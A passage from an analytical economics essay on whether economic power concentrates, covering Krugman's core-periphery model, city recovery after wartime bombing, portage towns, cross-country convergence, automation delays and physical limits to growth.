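Suppose every factory is in region 1, σ is 5, μ is 0.4, and T is 1.7. Region 1 then has all the factory workers and half the farmers, who together earn (1 + μ)/2, or 70 percent, of total income. Would a factory gain by moving to region 2?

Its workers would have to import nearly all their manufactured goods at 1.7 times the price. Since they spend 40 percent of their income on such goods, they would demand a wage 1.7^0.4, or 1.24, times as high. The factory's price would rise by the same proportion. In region 1, where its goods would now also bear the shipping cost, they would cost 2.1 times as much as competing brands, and its sales there would be only 5 percent of a typical factory's. In region 2 its goods would cost 27 percent less than imports, so it would sell 3.6 times as much there as a typical factory. Weighting the two markets by income gives

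0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 3.57 = 1.11.

If the factory moved, it would sell 11 percent more, but its costs would be 24 percent higher, so it stays in region 1. If T were 2, moving would raise its sales by 60 percent and its costs by 32 percent, so it would move.

In general, the factory's sales after moving, divided by the sales it would need to break even, are

v = ½ × T^(−μσ) × [(1 + μ) × T^(−(σ−1)) + (1 − μ) × T^(σ−1)].

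Full concentration can persist if v is below 1. In this example, v is 0.7/T^6 + 0.3 × T², which reaches 1 when T is about 1.81. This shipping factor is the *sustain point*, below which full concentration can persist.

### When an even spread is unstable

The *break point* is the shipping factor below which an even spread of industry is unstable. To find it, suppose that industry is evenly split and a few workers move from one region to the other. If real wages rise where they arrive, more workers follow. If real wages fall there, the workers go back. The equilibrium equations in Barbero and Zofío (2012), *The multiregional core-periphery model*, imply that the break point satisfies

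T^(σ−1) = (1 + μ)(ρ + μ) / [(1 − μ)(ρ − μ)], where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ = 5 and μ = 0.4, then ρ = 0.8 and the right-hand side is 7, so the break point is the fourth root of 7, or about 1.63. If μ were 0.8 or more, an even spread of industry would be unstable at any shipping cost.

Between 1.63 and 1.81, both an even spread and full concentration are stable, so the outcome depends on where industry starts. The table shows the share of industry a region must already have to attract the rest. These thresholds are calculated from the model's equations and are not published estimates.

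| Shipping factor | Share of industry a region needs to attract the rest |
|---|---|
| Above 1.81 | Industry spreads evenly from any starting point |
| 1.80 | 99% |
| 1.70 | 84% |
| 1.65 | 69% |
| Below 1.63 | Anything over 50% |

The range between the break point and the sustain point, where history determines whether industry concentrates, is much wider when people spend a larger share of their income, μ, on manufactured goods. If μ is 0.2, the break point is 1.26 and the sustain point is 1.27. If μ is 0.6, they are 2.30 and 5.00.

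Concentration is also hard to undo. If T falls from 1.7 to 1.6, evenly spread industry collects in one region. If T then returns to 1.7, industry stays concentrated, and it spreads out again only if T rises above 1.81.

### Abrupt in shipping costs, gradual in time

A small change in shipping costs can therefore have a large effect. If T falls from 1.64 to 1.62, one region's eventual share of industry can jump from 50 to 100 percent. The jump resembles the blow-up of a hyperbolic equation, but it is a change in the long-run outcome as shipping costs change, and it does not show how soon that outcome arrives.

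Krugman points out that his model has no explicit dynamics. Concentration takes as long as people need to migrate and build new factories. If 5 percent of the remaining workers left the losing region each year, it would still have half its industry after 13 or 14 years and a tenth after 45. Workers would probably leave more slowly at first, because the difference in real wages between the regions is close to zero when industry is almost evenly spread.

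Nothing in the model becomes infinite either. The core's share of industry stops at 100 percent, and its share of income stops well below that, because half the farmers still live in the other region. The final ratio of the two regions' incomes is

(1 + μ)/(1 − μ).

With μ at 0.4, the ratio is 2.3. A ratio of 100 would require people to spend 98 percent of their income on manufactured goods. Regional concentration alone therefore doesn't produce dominance unless hardly any income is tied to a fixed place.

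### Regions that are not identical

With more than two regions, geography rather than history can determine where industry concentrates. Barbero and Zofío compare four regions spaced evenly around a ring with four arranged as a star, where goods moving between the outer regions pass through the centre. On the ring, no region is better placed than another, and industry can concentrate in any of them. If shipping costs then rise far enough, factories first move to the region on the opposite side of the ring. If those two regions each have half the industry, real wages there are about 9 percent higher than in the two regions without any.

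In the star, an even spread of industry isn't an equilibrium at any shipping cost above zero, because the central region always has an advantage. Industry concentrated there can also survive higher shipping costs than it could on the ring. When places differ this much, a slight head start matters less. A city may therefore recover from a disaster because of a good harbour or because of the industry that survived.

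### Japanese cities after the bombing

The American bombing of Japan in 1945 suddenly changed the relative sizes of cities. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, used it to test whether a temporary shock can permanently change a city's size. They compared the growth of 303 cities before and after 1947, using deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the effect of bombing on wartime growth.

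For every percentage point of growth a city lost because of the bombing, it grew about 1.05 points more between 1947 and 1960 (standard error 0.1). The typical city had therefore fully regained its relative size within 15 years. With an adjustment for prewar growth, the estimated recovery is about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government aid explains little of the recovery. In the most heavily damaged cities, which grew by 55 to 96 percent, aid accounted for less than one percentage point of growth.

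Hiroshima and Nagasaki both returned to their pre-war growth trends, although Hiroshima took somewhat longer. Returning refugees can't explain this, because the bombs immediately killed at least 21 percent of Hiroshima's population and at least 8.5 percent of Nagasaki's. They may explain the recovery of the other bombed cities, since most people who left those cities were refugees and may simply have gone home.

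In a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found no support for multiple equilibria, meaning more than one stable outcome. Cities typically recovered even the particular industries they had before the war.

These results show that abrupt, permanent changes in city size are rare, even after enormous shocks. They don't rule out several stable outcomes, because a shock can have a permanent effect only if it pushes a city past a threshold. In Krugman's model with T at 1.5, a region with all the industry would regain what it lost to the other region unless it lost more than half.

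Expectations can also help a city recover. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* examines Hiroshima, where the bomb destroyed the centre but spared the outskirts. The city's pre-war structure returned within five years. In a model fitted to the data, this recovery results from the strong advantages of density and people's belief that the centre would recover. If enough people expect a place to recover, moving back becomes worthwhile for each of them, so it can recover even if different expectations would have led to a different city.

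Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes research by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, who found that bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japanese cities did, but those in East Germany did not. East Germany had a centrally planned economy, so its cities are a poor test of a model in which workers and firms choose where to go.

Davis and Weinstein also collected data on Japanese regions over 8,000 years. They think natural advantages determine which regions are densely populated, while increasing returns affect how concentrated the population is. The rankings of regions by density in 725 and 1998 have a correlation of 0.71. But the share of people in the five largest regions rose from 18 percent in 1872, when Japan was starting to industrialise, to 41 percent in 1998. In Krugman's model, concentration increases as manufacturing expands and transport gets cheaper.

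### West German cities near the new border

The bombing left the advantages of each location largely intact, but the division of Germany permanently cut some cities off from their customers and suppliers. Redding and Sturm (2008) studied 119 West German cities, 20 of them within 75 kilometres of the border with East Germany. Military planners had drawn the border to divide the population among the occupying armies. Before the war, the cities near the border had grown at similar rates to the others.

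After division, the cities near the border grew about 0.75 percentage points a year more slowly than the others. Over the 38 years from 1950 to 1988, this made them about 25 percent smaller relative to the other cities. (Redding and Sturm put the decline at around one third, which is how much the other cities gained relative to those near the border.)

The effect was larger for small cities, at 1.1 points a year compared with 0.4 for large ones. Lost trade would explain this difference, since small cities depend more on customers elsewhere. Cities more than 75 kilometres from the border showed no clear loss. Redding and Sturm also found that neither war damage nor the cities' mix of industries could explain the decline.

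The growth gap narrowed from 1.25 percentage points a year in the 1950s to 0.4 in the 1980s, which suggests that the cities were approaching new stable sizes. They therefore took decades to adjust to the sudden sealing of a border. Even if the average gap had persisted, one of two equally large cities would have needed about 610 years to become 100 times as large as the other.

This is strong evidence that access to buyers and suppliers affects where people live. It doesn't show that more than one outcome was possible, because the border permanently changed market access, and cities would have adjusted to that even if only one outcome had been stable. In Redding and Sturm's model, crowding also counteracts concentration, since a growing city raises the price of things that can't be shipped in, such as land for housing.

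After reunification in 1990, the cities near the former border began to grow faster than the others. That fits a gradual, reversible response to market access, although the change was small and the data end in 2002.

### Towns at old portage sites

The best evidence that history can determine where cities are comes from places that lost their original advantage. Before railways, boats travelling inland in North America had to stop at rapids and waterfalls, where people carried the cargo overland, a practice called *portage*. Traders met at these sites, and some of the sites became towns. Richmond, Virginia, grew up at the falls of the James River, where tobacco from inland was loaded onto ocean-going ships. Canals and railways made such stops unnecessary in the nineteenth century.

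Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, compared places near portage sites with other places in the same river basins. They focused on the fall line, where rivers in the southeastern United States cross their last rapids before the sea. To avoid selecting only successful sites, they counted every point where a river crosses this line as a portage site, whether or not a town had formed there.

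In 2000, census tracts within 15 miles of a portage site were about three times as densely populated as comparable places, and counties about 2.5 times. Satellite images showed about 1.7 times as much light at night. (Bleakley and Lin give these differences as 50 to 110 percent because they read differences in logarithms directly as percentages.) Sites with a larger river basin upstream, and so more potential trade in the past, are also more densely populated today.

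Bleakley and Lin found no sign that these towns shrank after portage ended, although they should have if natural advantages alone determined city size. The towns reached their present relative density in the early twentieth century, when boats no longer used the portages.

Only a small fraction of today's housing dates from the portage era, and that fraction is lower near portage sites than elsewhere, so old buildings probably aren't what kept people there. Housing prices near the sites are similar to those in other places of the same density. Bleakley and Lin found no better explanation in transport infrastructure or social ties, although they can't rule out some other lasting investment. They think the old trading posts solved a coordination problem, in which people wanted to live near one another and many similar places would have suited them.

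This is evidence that several outcomes were possible, because without portage the same landscape could have supported cities elsewhere. Bleakley and Lin suggest that the Japanese results may differ because Japan's land is more varied than the flat areas they studied, which gives natural advantages more influence. The portage towns also lost their natural advantage but kept their people and buildings, while the bombed cities lost people and buildings but kept their natural advantages. In both cases the cities stayed where they were, as Krugman's model predicts for a place that has already gained enough industry.

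## Whether richer countries pull away from poorer ones

Workers in Krugman's model can leave a region that is losing its industry, but few people can move from a poor country to a rich one. If increasing returns give some countries an advantage, that advantage should therefore appear in their people's incomes. Economists have looked for it mainly by comparing how fast rich and poor countries grow.

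*Unconditional convergence* means that poorer countries grow faster on average than richer ones. *Conditional convergence* means that a poorer country grows faster than a richer one with the same saving, schooling and institutions. Under conditional convergence, each country approaches its own income level, so one that saves little can stay poor. *Convergence clubs* are groups of countries that approach different income levels depending on where they start.

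The usual measure of convergence is the fraction of the income gap that closes each year. Dividing this rate by a country's growth rate and reversing the sign gives the exponent, which is the percentage change in the growth rate per one percent rise in income. For a country growing at 2 percent a year, convergence of 2 percent a year corresponds to an exponent of −1. Unconditional convergence implies a negative exponent across all countries, while conditional convergence implies one only among otherwise similar countries. If countries form clubs that converge to different income levels, the exponent is negative near each level and positive around the threshold between them.

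These exponents refer to income per person, whereas ε refers to total size. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) reports that American income per person was nine times India's in 2017. But India had about four times as many people, so total American output was only a little over twice India's. A country's share of world output depends on the total, which can rise through population growth without anyone getting richer.

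### Two percent a year

Robert Solow's 1956 growth model predicts convergence because each additional machine adds less to output when the number of workers is fixed. Poor countries have few machines per worker, so they should earn higher returns on new ones. The table shows two tests of this prediction. Negative rates mean divergence.

| Sample | Annual convergence, no controls | Annual convergence among similar economies |
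|---|---|---|
| 98 countries, 1960–1985 (Barro and Sala-i-Martin) | −0.4% | 1.8% |
| 20 rich countries, 1960–1985 (Barro and Sala-i-Martin) | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 48 American states, 1963–1986 (Barro and Sala-i-Martin) | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 98 countries, 1960–1985 (Mankiw and colleagues) | −0.4% | 1.4% |
| 22 rich countries, 1960–1985 (Mankiw and colleagues) | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1992), in *Convergence*, adjusted the country figures for school enrolment, government consumption, political violence and price distortions. Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *The Empirics of Economic Growth*, adjusted for investment, population growth and schooling. The adjustments matter most in the large samples, where countries differ most. Barro and Sala-i-Martin calculate that sub-Saharan Africa's income per person would have grown by over 6 percent a year if the region had been approaching the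 same income path as the United States. Income per person actually grew by 0.8 percent a year.

A country that closes 2 percent of the gap to its own long-run income level each year covers half the gap in 35 years. That level depends on how much the country invests. In the version of Solow's model that Mankiw and colleagues favour, a country that invests twice as large a share of its output in both machines and schooling as another country ends up four times as rich per person. Its lead then stops growing, unlike the saver's lead over the spender.

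### Divergence since 1870

Over a longer period, rich countries did pull away. Few poor countries have income records from the nineteenth century, so Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, estimated the lowest income they could have had. He argued that no country in 1870 could have had an income per person below 250 dollars a year (in 1985 prices), because a poorer population could not have eaten enough to sustain itself. American income per person roughly quadrupled between 1870 and 1960. In 1960, 42 of 125 countries still had incomes per person below 1,000 dollars, so they must have grown more slowly than the United States.

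By this method, the ratio between the richest and poorest countries rose from 8.7 in 1870 to 38.5 in 1960 and 45.2 in 1990. The average for 17 rich countries rose from 2.4 to 4.5 times the average for everyone else. At that pace, the rich-country average would take almost 600 more years to reach 100 times the average for everyone else.

The average incomes imply an exponent between 0.4 and 0.7 for 1870 to 1960, depending on whether we use the gap at the end or the start of the period. For 1960 to 1990 the exponent is only about 0.05. The estimate for the earlier period is probably too high, because the 17 countries are those that ended up rich. Pritchett makes a similar point about convergence among the 17, that a country that was poor in 1870 could join the list only by catching up.

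### Clubs and poverty traps

In the 1990s the economist Danny Quah argued that the middle of the world income distribution was emptying as some countries caught up and others stagnated, leaving one group of rich countries and another of poor ones. In *Local Versus Global Convergence Across National Economies*, Durlauf and Johnson challenged the assumption of Mankiw and colleagues that all countries share one production function, and argued that countries converge within groups rather than toward a common level. Peter Phillips and Donggyu Sul later developed a method that sorts countries into clubs by how their incomes move, so researchers don't have to choose the groups in advance.

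A *poverty trap* is one possible cause of clubs. Suppose people can always earn 420 dollars a year without capital, which is just enough to live on, and they save 30 percent of any income above that. With capital of k dollars per person, they can instead earn 20 × √k dollars a year. Wear and population growth reduce capital per person by 6 percent each year.

At an income of 600 dollars, people own 900 dollars of capital each. They save 54 dollars and lose 54 dollars, so their income stays the same. At 800 dollars they save more than they lose, and income climbs to 1,400. At 500 dollars they lose more than they save, and income falls to 420. Two countries that start at 590 and 610 dollars therefore end up at 420 and 1,400, even though they follow the same rules.

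Whether a country is in the trap does not depend on its population, so a country of 500 million people can be in it while one of 5 million escapes. The final ratio is also only 3.3, so a trap can keep a country poor without richer countries taking over the world economy.

Recent growth doesn't fit a simple poverty trap. In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You (2021) found no income threshold above which countries start to catch up. Growth accelerated in every quarter of countries except the richest during the 1990s and early 2000s. Patel and colleagues found that middle-income countries have grown faster than both rich and poor ones since the mid-1980s, which is the opposite of what we would expect if countries were splitting into a rich group and a poor group with few in between.

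### Convergence since the 1990s

Two 2021 papers found that unconditional divergence had ended. Kremer and colleagues found that incomes diverged by 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 but converged by 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. Patel and colleagues estimated convergence of 0.43 percent a year for 124 countries between 2000 and 2019 (standard error 0.16). At that speed, a typical poor country would need about 170 years to cover half the distance to its long-run level. For a country growing at 2 percent, the exponent is about −0.2.

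Growth sped up in poor countries and slowed down in rich ones. The share of low-income countries with negative average growth also fell, from 42 percent in the 1980s to 16 percent in the 2000s and 2010s.

Acemoglu and Molina disagree, and in *Converging to Converge?* they attribute the result to the lack of *country fixed effects*, which allow each country its own long-run income level. Kremer and colleagues agree that including fixed effects changes the estimate a lot. Countries then move toward their own levels at 10 percent a year or more throughout the period, with no change around 1990. But fixed effects remove the lasting differences between countries, which determine whether rich countries stay ahead. When Kremer and colleagues let each country's level change from decade to decade, the levels moved closer together after 1990.

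Comparisons between countries also don't show how wealth is diverging or converging between individual owners. *Growing Pains?*, a comment on the same paper, points out that inequality within countries rose while countries converged. A rich family in a poor country may have contributed to convergence between countries while pulling away from other families there.

Since 2020 the catch-up has weakened. The World Bank (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, income per person was below its 2019 level in about one in four developing economies and above it in nearly all advanced economies. The Bank later found that nearly half of developing economies have failed to narrow the gap with rich countries since 2019 (Fortune, 2026). In the January forecast that BusinessDay describes, income per person in developing economies is about 12 percent of that in advanced economies.

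Middle- and low-income countries did gain share of total world output in 2025, partly because their populations grow faster. Output grew by 1.9 percent in high-income countries, 4.6 percent in middle-income countries and 5.0 percent in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (June 2026). In the same report, the Bank expects developing economies other than China and India to lose nearly a decade of convergence in income per person.

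The largest economy hasn't pulled away in total output either. Basis Point Insight's *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling* puts the American share of world output at 31.4 percent in 2001 and just above 26 percent in 2026, although exchange rates also affect such shares.

### Whether large economies grow faster

Rich countries could pull away from poorer ones because they have better schools or more stable governments, even if their size gives them no advantage. To detect a positive ε, we would have to compare large and small economies with similar incomes per person.

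Pritchett's figures for rich countries allow a rough check of whether larger economies grow faster. Germany and Denmark both had incomes of about 1,600 dollars per person in 1870, and both grew by 1.66 percent a year until 1960, although Germany had roughly 20 times as many people. With ε at 0.1, Germany's growth rate should have been about a third higher than Denmark's. The United States did grow faster than Belgium from a similar starting income, at 1.70 percent a year compared with 1.05. But Canada grew faster than Italy, at 1.85 percent compared with 1.54, with about a seventh of the population and a slightly higher starting income.

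A few pairs of countries can't rule out a small effect, especially when the countries were chosen because they are rich today. These countries also traded with one another and copied one another's technology, unlike the societies on Kremer's isolated land masses.

In 1995, Charles Jones objected to some earlier models in which more research means faster growth, because American growth had not risen as research staff multiplied. Pritchett illustrates how steady that growth was by showing that a trend fitted to American income per person from 1870 to 1929 predicts the 1994 level to within 10 percent.

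The American economy grew about 50-fold between 1870 and 1990. If ψ were 0.1, its growth rate would have risen by about half over that period. It did not rise that much, which is strong evidence against even a ψ this small in an economy that depends on human workers and researchers.

It is much weaker evidence about an automated economy, in which reinvested output would also add researchers. Even if Jones's observation means that ideas get harder to find, the earlier calculation gives such an economy an exponent of 0.5.

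### When countries can build their workers

The force behind conditional convergence also depends on labour. In the model of Mankiw and colleagues, the annual rate of convergence is

(1 − a) × (n + g + d),

where a is the part of production that comes from inputs a country can accumulate, n is population growth, g is technological progress and d is depreciation. If machines and education account for two thirds of production and the second bracket is 6 percent, the rate is 2 percent.

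Machines that replace workers would raise a, the share of production that comes from accumulable inputs. If that share rose to 95 percent, with land accounting for the other 5 percent, convergence would slow to 0.3 percent a year, and covering half the distance would take 230 years. A country that invested twice as large a share of its output as another would pull enormously far ahead before its lead levelled off, as in the earlier example of the saver and the spender with the same land share.

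So the past is a poor guide to whether, after automation, diminishing returns would limit the lead a country gains by saving. It is a better guide to the effects of copying technology, which don't depend on labour being scarce. Barro and Sala-i-Martin note that the spread of technology can make poor countries catch up even when returns to capital are constant. But the evidence on copying comes from a period when countries sold their best machines abroad and published much of their research.

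### Catching up after automation

Even if poor countries eventually get the same technology, a delay can widen the gap. Suppose automation raises growth in rich countries from 2 to 18 percent a year, and the same acceleration reaches poor countries ten years later. Once both have completed it, the ratio of their incomes has increased by a factor of

e^(0.16 × 10) = 5,

whatever path the acceleration took. Today's ratio of about 8 would become about 41. A delay of 16 years would bring it to 100.

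Low wages are one reason to expect poor countries to automate later. Suppose a worker earns 50,000 dollars a year in a rich country and 2,000 in a poor one. A machine that can do the job is worth buying in the rich country once it costs less than 50,000 dollars a year. If its cost halves every three years, employers in the poor country have no reason to buy it for another 14 years. If the cost halves every year, they wait less than five. Faster technical progress therefore shortens the delay, though the poor country loses more from each year of it.

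Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and have less reliable electricity. In a 2020 model by Cristian Alonso, Andrew Berg and co-authors, better robots benefit rich countries more because high wages lead them to use more robots. Investment then flows from poor countries to rich ones, which temporarily lowers output in the poor countries.

Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread across countries over two centuries. They found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use them has widened. AI has arrived in Benin once someone there uses a chatbot on a phone, but its effect on output depends on how many farms, factories and offices use it.

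AI could shorten the delay by supplying skills that poor countries lack. A chemical plant in Nigeria might no longer need engineers who are hard to hire. Demand for minerals could also raise incomes in the countries that export them. But several countries that caught up in the twentieth century began by exporting manufactured goods made by low-wage workers, and cheap robots would remove that advantage.

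Whether the gap later closes depends on what still drives growth. If growth comes mainly from ideas that anyone can copy, poor countries could catch up quickly. If it comes from accumulating machines, and all countries reinvest at the same rate, the ratio of 41 becomes permanent. Poor countries could reduce it by reinvesting more, but even if they grew at 20 percent a year while rich countries grew at 18 percent, catching up would take about 186 years.

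## What physical limits to growth do to final shares

In that example, catching up takes 186 years and requires rich countries to grow at 18 percent a year throughout. Their output would rise more than 100 trillion-fold, which the Earth could not support. The final size ratio therefore depends on how much growth is possible before physical limits stop it.

### A ceiling shared by everyone

The simplest way to include a limit is to multiply every actor's growth by the same factor, 1 − X/K. Here X is the total size of all actors, and K is the *ceiling*, the largest total that physical resources allow:

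dx_i/dt = c × s_i × x_i^(1+ε) × (1 − X/K).

The factor is close to 1 while the economy is small, falls to one half when X is half of K, and approaches zero at the ceiling. Since it is the same for everybody, we can remove it with a shared clock, as we did with shared technology. The clock now slows down as the economy fills up, but the formula for two actors who reinvest equally still holds:

R^ε − 1 = (R0^ε − 1) × G^ε.

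The ceiling therefore makes the leader take longer to reach each size ratio, but doesn't change how much it must grow to get there. When the total approaches K, G stops rising, and R stops with it. This holds even if new technology raises K, as long as K is the same for everyone.

Suppose the leader starts 10 percent ahead and can double ten more times. The final ratio of leader to follower is about 100 when ε is 1, but only 1.2 when ε is 0.1. When ε is 0.1, even thirty doublings raise the ratio only to 2.1, which leaves the follower with nearly a third of the total.

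A ceiling gives the spender less protection. With ε at zero, ten doublings still make the saver 32 times as rich.

### Energy and materials on Earth

To estimate how many doublings remain, we start with energy and assume that wealth rises in proportion to energy use. The world now uses about 18 trillion watts. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, designs a minimal solar power system in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026). Panels covering all land would supply about 6,000 trillion watts, or 8.4 doublings of present use.

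Binder compares the materials this system needs with known deposits. The system would exhaust current reserves (deposits worth mining today) of iodine and caesium at around 100 trillion watts, after two or three doublings, and tin would run short before 1,000 trillion watts. Iodine is also available from seawater, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible.

Copper could limit growth sooner than he suggests. He expects it to run short only once panels cover most land, but his figures imply that all known copper resources, about 1.5 billion tonnes, would be used up at 1,700 trillion watts, less than a third of the way there. Aluminium could replace copper in many uses, though it makes motors and transformers bulkier.

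Scarcity raises costs long before a material runs out. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates that extracting copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings. This would lower a growth rate of 79 percent a year by only about 2 percentage points. Oil is scarcer, since building four times today's capital would use up most of it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects new technology to transform production well before minerals run short, so limits based on today's methods may be too low.

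Making a metal from ore takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the method. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, so better processes could at most double the amount of new metal a given energy supply can produce. For Binder's whole solar system, the gap is a factor of three to four, or up to two doublings. He warns against taking the precise figures too seriously.

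### Waste heat and robots

All the energy an economy uses eventually becomes heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* calls this the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around.

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight and radiates roughly the same amount. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so nuclear power that added 10 percent to this heat would warm the surface by about 7 degrees Celsius, before counting feedbacks such as extra water vapour. Energy use would reach that level after 9.4 doublings. Solar panels add less heat, because much of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.

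Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that energy use could grow a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold, or 10 to 13 doublings. At the upper figure, energy use would be close to the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, including what falls on oceans and clouds.

They also estimate how many robots the Earth could support. If 5 percent of incoming sunlight powered robots that used 100 watts each, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, which leaves room for a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings.

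The economy as a whole does not have room for those 30 doublings, because humanoid robots make up almost none of its present wealth. 100 trillion robots would be 12,000 times the 8.3 billion people alive today, which is less than 14 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and the calculation leaves out the factories and other machines that robots would need. The 5 percent also comes to 10,000 trillion watts, more than Binder's panels would supply if they covered all the world's land.

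### From the Earth to the Sun

Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. The billionfold increase in output mentioned earlier therefore starts from an economy that already uses all of the Earth's sunlight. Energy use could double about 44 times from its present level before it equalled all the energy the Sun emits.

The table shows the size ratio at which growth would stop. The middle columns assume a 10 percent lead and equal reinvestment. The last column assumes the saver and spender start with equal wealth and ε is zero.

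| Energy available | Doublings | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | Saver to spender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 8.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 34 | 18 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 13.4 | 1.3 | 38 | 1,100 | 105 |
| The Sun's entire output | 44.3 | 6.5 | 51 billion | 2 trillion | 4.6 million |

These ratios assume that the leader grows by the same factor as the total. A leader whose share rises from half to nearly all of the total goes through almost one more doubling than the total does, which would raise the highest ratios by up to a factor of two. Each twofold improvement in technology's output per unit of energy would also add a doubling.

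With an exponent of 0.1, roughly the upper end of what the evidence on fortunes suggests, a 10 percent lead hardly changes before growth on Earth ends. Even if growth continued until it used the Sun's entire output, the party that started behind would still have a 13 percent share. A difference in reinvestment matters much more, since the share of the party that reinvests less falls to between 1 and 5 percent even when growth is limited to Earth.

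### Whether followers catch up at the limit

The shared ceiling assumes that scarcity slows everyone by the same percentage. Countries with their own land and minerals could instead have separate ceilings. If each actor's growth depends on its own factor, 1 − x_i/K_i, the larger one can stop while the smaller one keeps growing. Their final ratio is K1/K2, regardless of their starting sizes or ε.

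Davidson makes a similar argument about technology. Suppose the United States used better technology to reach 90 percent of world output. Once it ran out of improvements to make, its growth would stop, and other countries would catch up. A country following the same path 3.3 years behind would catch up 3.3 years after the United States stopped growing.

The leader could avoid this by first claiming unowned resources, especially sunlight in space. If it claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it had 90 percent of world output, followers could copy all its technology and still have only a ninth of its energy. Its temporary lead would become permanent, although its share would not rise.

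To increase its share this way, a country would need claims more than proportional to its size. Davidson asks whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take over 90 percent of the resources. That country would be 1.5 times as large as everyone else combined but would get nine times their resources. If claims depended only on size, they would have to grow as size to the power of 5.4.

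Starting early could have the same effect. If industry in space grew exponentially, a leader that completed a little over three doublings before anyone else began would be nine times as large as a follower that started from the same size. The ratio would stay at nine if both then grew equally fast until they had claimed everything.

Davidson does not settle whether claims would be proportional. Other countries might refuse to let the leader take everything, because it could then dominate them. The leader might overcome their resistance with a binding promise to respect their sovereignty. He concludes that without some winner-takes-all advantage, resources in space could preserve dominance but not create it.

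### Trading and replacing a fixed stock

Even after resources are divided up, owners can sell them. In the earlier example, two owners consume 1 and 3 percent of their wealth each year. When the total cannot grow, they consume all the income between them, so the yield on their assets lies between 1 and 3 percent. The second owner consumes more than it earns and must sell assets to the first. If they start equal, the first still becomes 100 times as rich after 230 years. But an owner who consumes only half of its income never has to sell, so its share can stay the same.

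Machines also wear out, even when their total number is fixed. If owners have permanent rights to land and sunlight, they can each replace their own machines and keep their shares. But if 10 percent of machines wear out each year and their places go to owners in proportion to what they reinvest, the saver keeps gaining on the spender. If the two reach the ceiling with equal wealth, the saver has 100 times as much as the spender 85 years later. A physical limit therefore freezes shares only if the scarce resources have secure owners who don't need to sell.

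### Competition for a fixed total

Bartolucci and Bauermann (2026), in *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource*, study a harsher kind of competition. Their model repeatedly pairs actors at random. If the richer has x and the poorer has y, the poorer pays

η × (x^α − y^α),

or everything it has if that is less. The constant η sets the size of payments, and the *bias exponent*, α, determines how much the advantage of being rich increases with wealth. With η at 0.01 and α at 1, an actor with 110 units takes 0.1 units from one with 100. Actors that reach zero drop out permanently.

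With many actors, the average change in an actor's wealth is

dx/dt = μ × (x^α − x_c^α),

where μ sets the speed and x_c is a *critical size*. Actors above it grow and those below it shrink. When α is 1, the critical size is the average wealth of the remaining actors. It rises as poor actors drop out, so an actor can gain wealth for years and then start losing it because the critical size has overtaken it.

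Once the distribution has settled into a stable shape, the critical size follows

dx_c/dt = λ × μ × x_c^α,

where λ is a constant. This is the growth equation for a single economy with ε = α − 1, even though the total in this model never grows.

| Bias exponent | Critical size | Number of remaining actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Rises as the square of time | Falls as one over the square of time |
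| 1 | Rises exponentially | Falls exponentially |
| Above 1 | Becomes infinite at a finite date | Falls toward zero by that date |

No actor can have more than the total wealth, so the equation for α above 1 must fail before the critical size becomes infinite. Bartolucci and Bauermann find no stable shape for the distribution when α is above 1. For α = 1/2, they ran 50 simulations in which actors started with almost equal wealth. The results matched the equations closely, though random variation increased as fewer actors remained.

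Wealth concentrates even when α is below 1, whereas growth with a negative ε brings two owners closer together. The difference comes from the term x_c^α, which subtracts the same amount from everyone. A loss of 5 units is 0.5% of the wealth of an actor with 1,000 but half the wealth of one with 10. Under the shared ceiling, scarcity reduces everyone's growth by the same percentage, and nobody loses wealth.

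Suppose two actors have 110 and 100 units, α is 1 and μ is 5 percent a year. The gap between them grows by 5 percent a year, and the follower has nothing left after 61 years. Under a shared ceiling with ε at zero and equal reinvestment, the leader would stay 10 percent ahead forever.

Bartolucci and Bauermann illustrate the model with American farms. Total farmland has stayed roughly constant since the mid-twentieth century, while bankruptcies and mergers have reduced the number of farms and increased their average size. This is weak evidence for the model, because the average must rise whenever fewer farms divide the same land, even if they merge at random. German municipalities fit the model better, since the larger ones have tended to grow and the smaller ones to shrink. But size may not be the cause of this pattern, and neither example gives an estimate of α for wealth.

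The dividing line at α = 1 also depends on how often actors trade. The model assumes that each actor trades at a constant rate, however few others remain. If each pair trades at a constant rate instead, the survivors trade less often as others drop out, and α − 1 replaces α in the equation for the critical size. For α = 1.5, the critical size then grows as the square of time instead of becoming infinite in finite time.

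As a description of wealth, the model leaves out production, saving and consumption. It also makes the poorer side lose in every trade, and Bartolucci and Bauermann acknowledge that it cannot explain where this bias comes from. People rarely agree to trades that make them poorer, and they can refuse a bad trade and keep what they have unless someone takes it by force. The model better describes shops competing for a fixed number of customers, because a small shop can lose business without agreeing to anything.

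## Conflict and seizure between unequal actors

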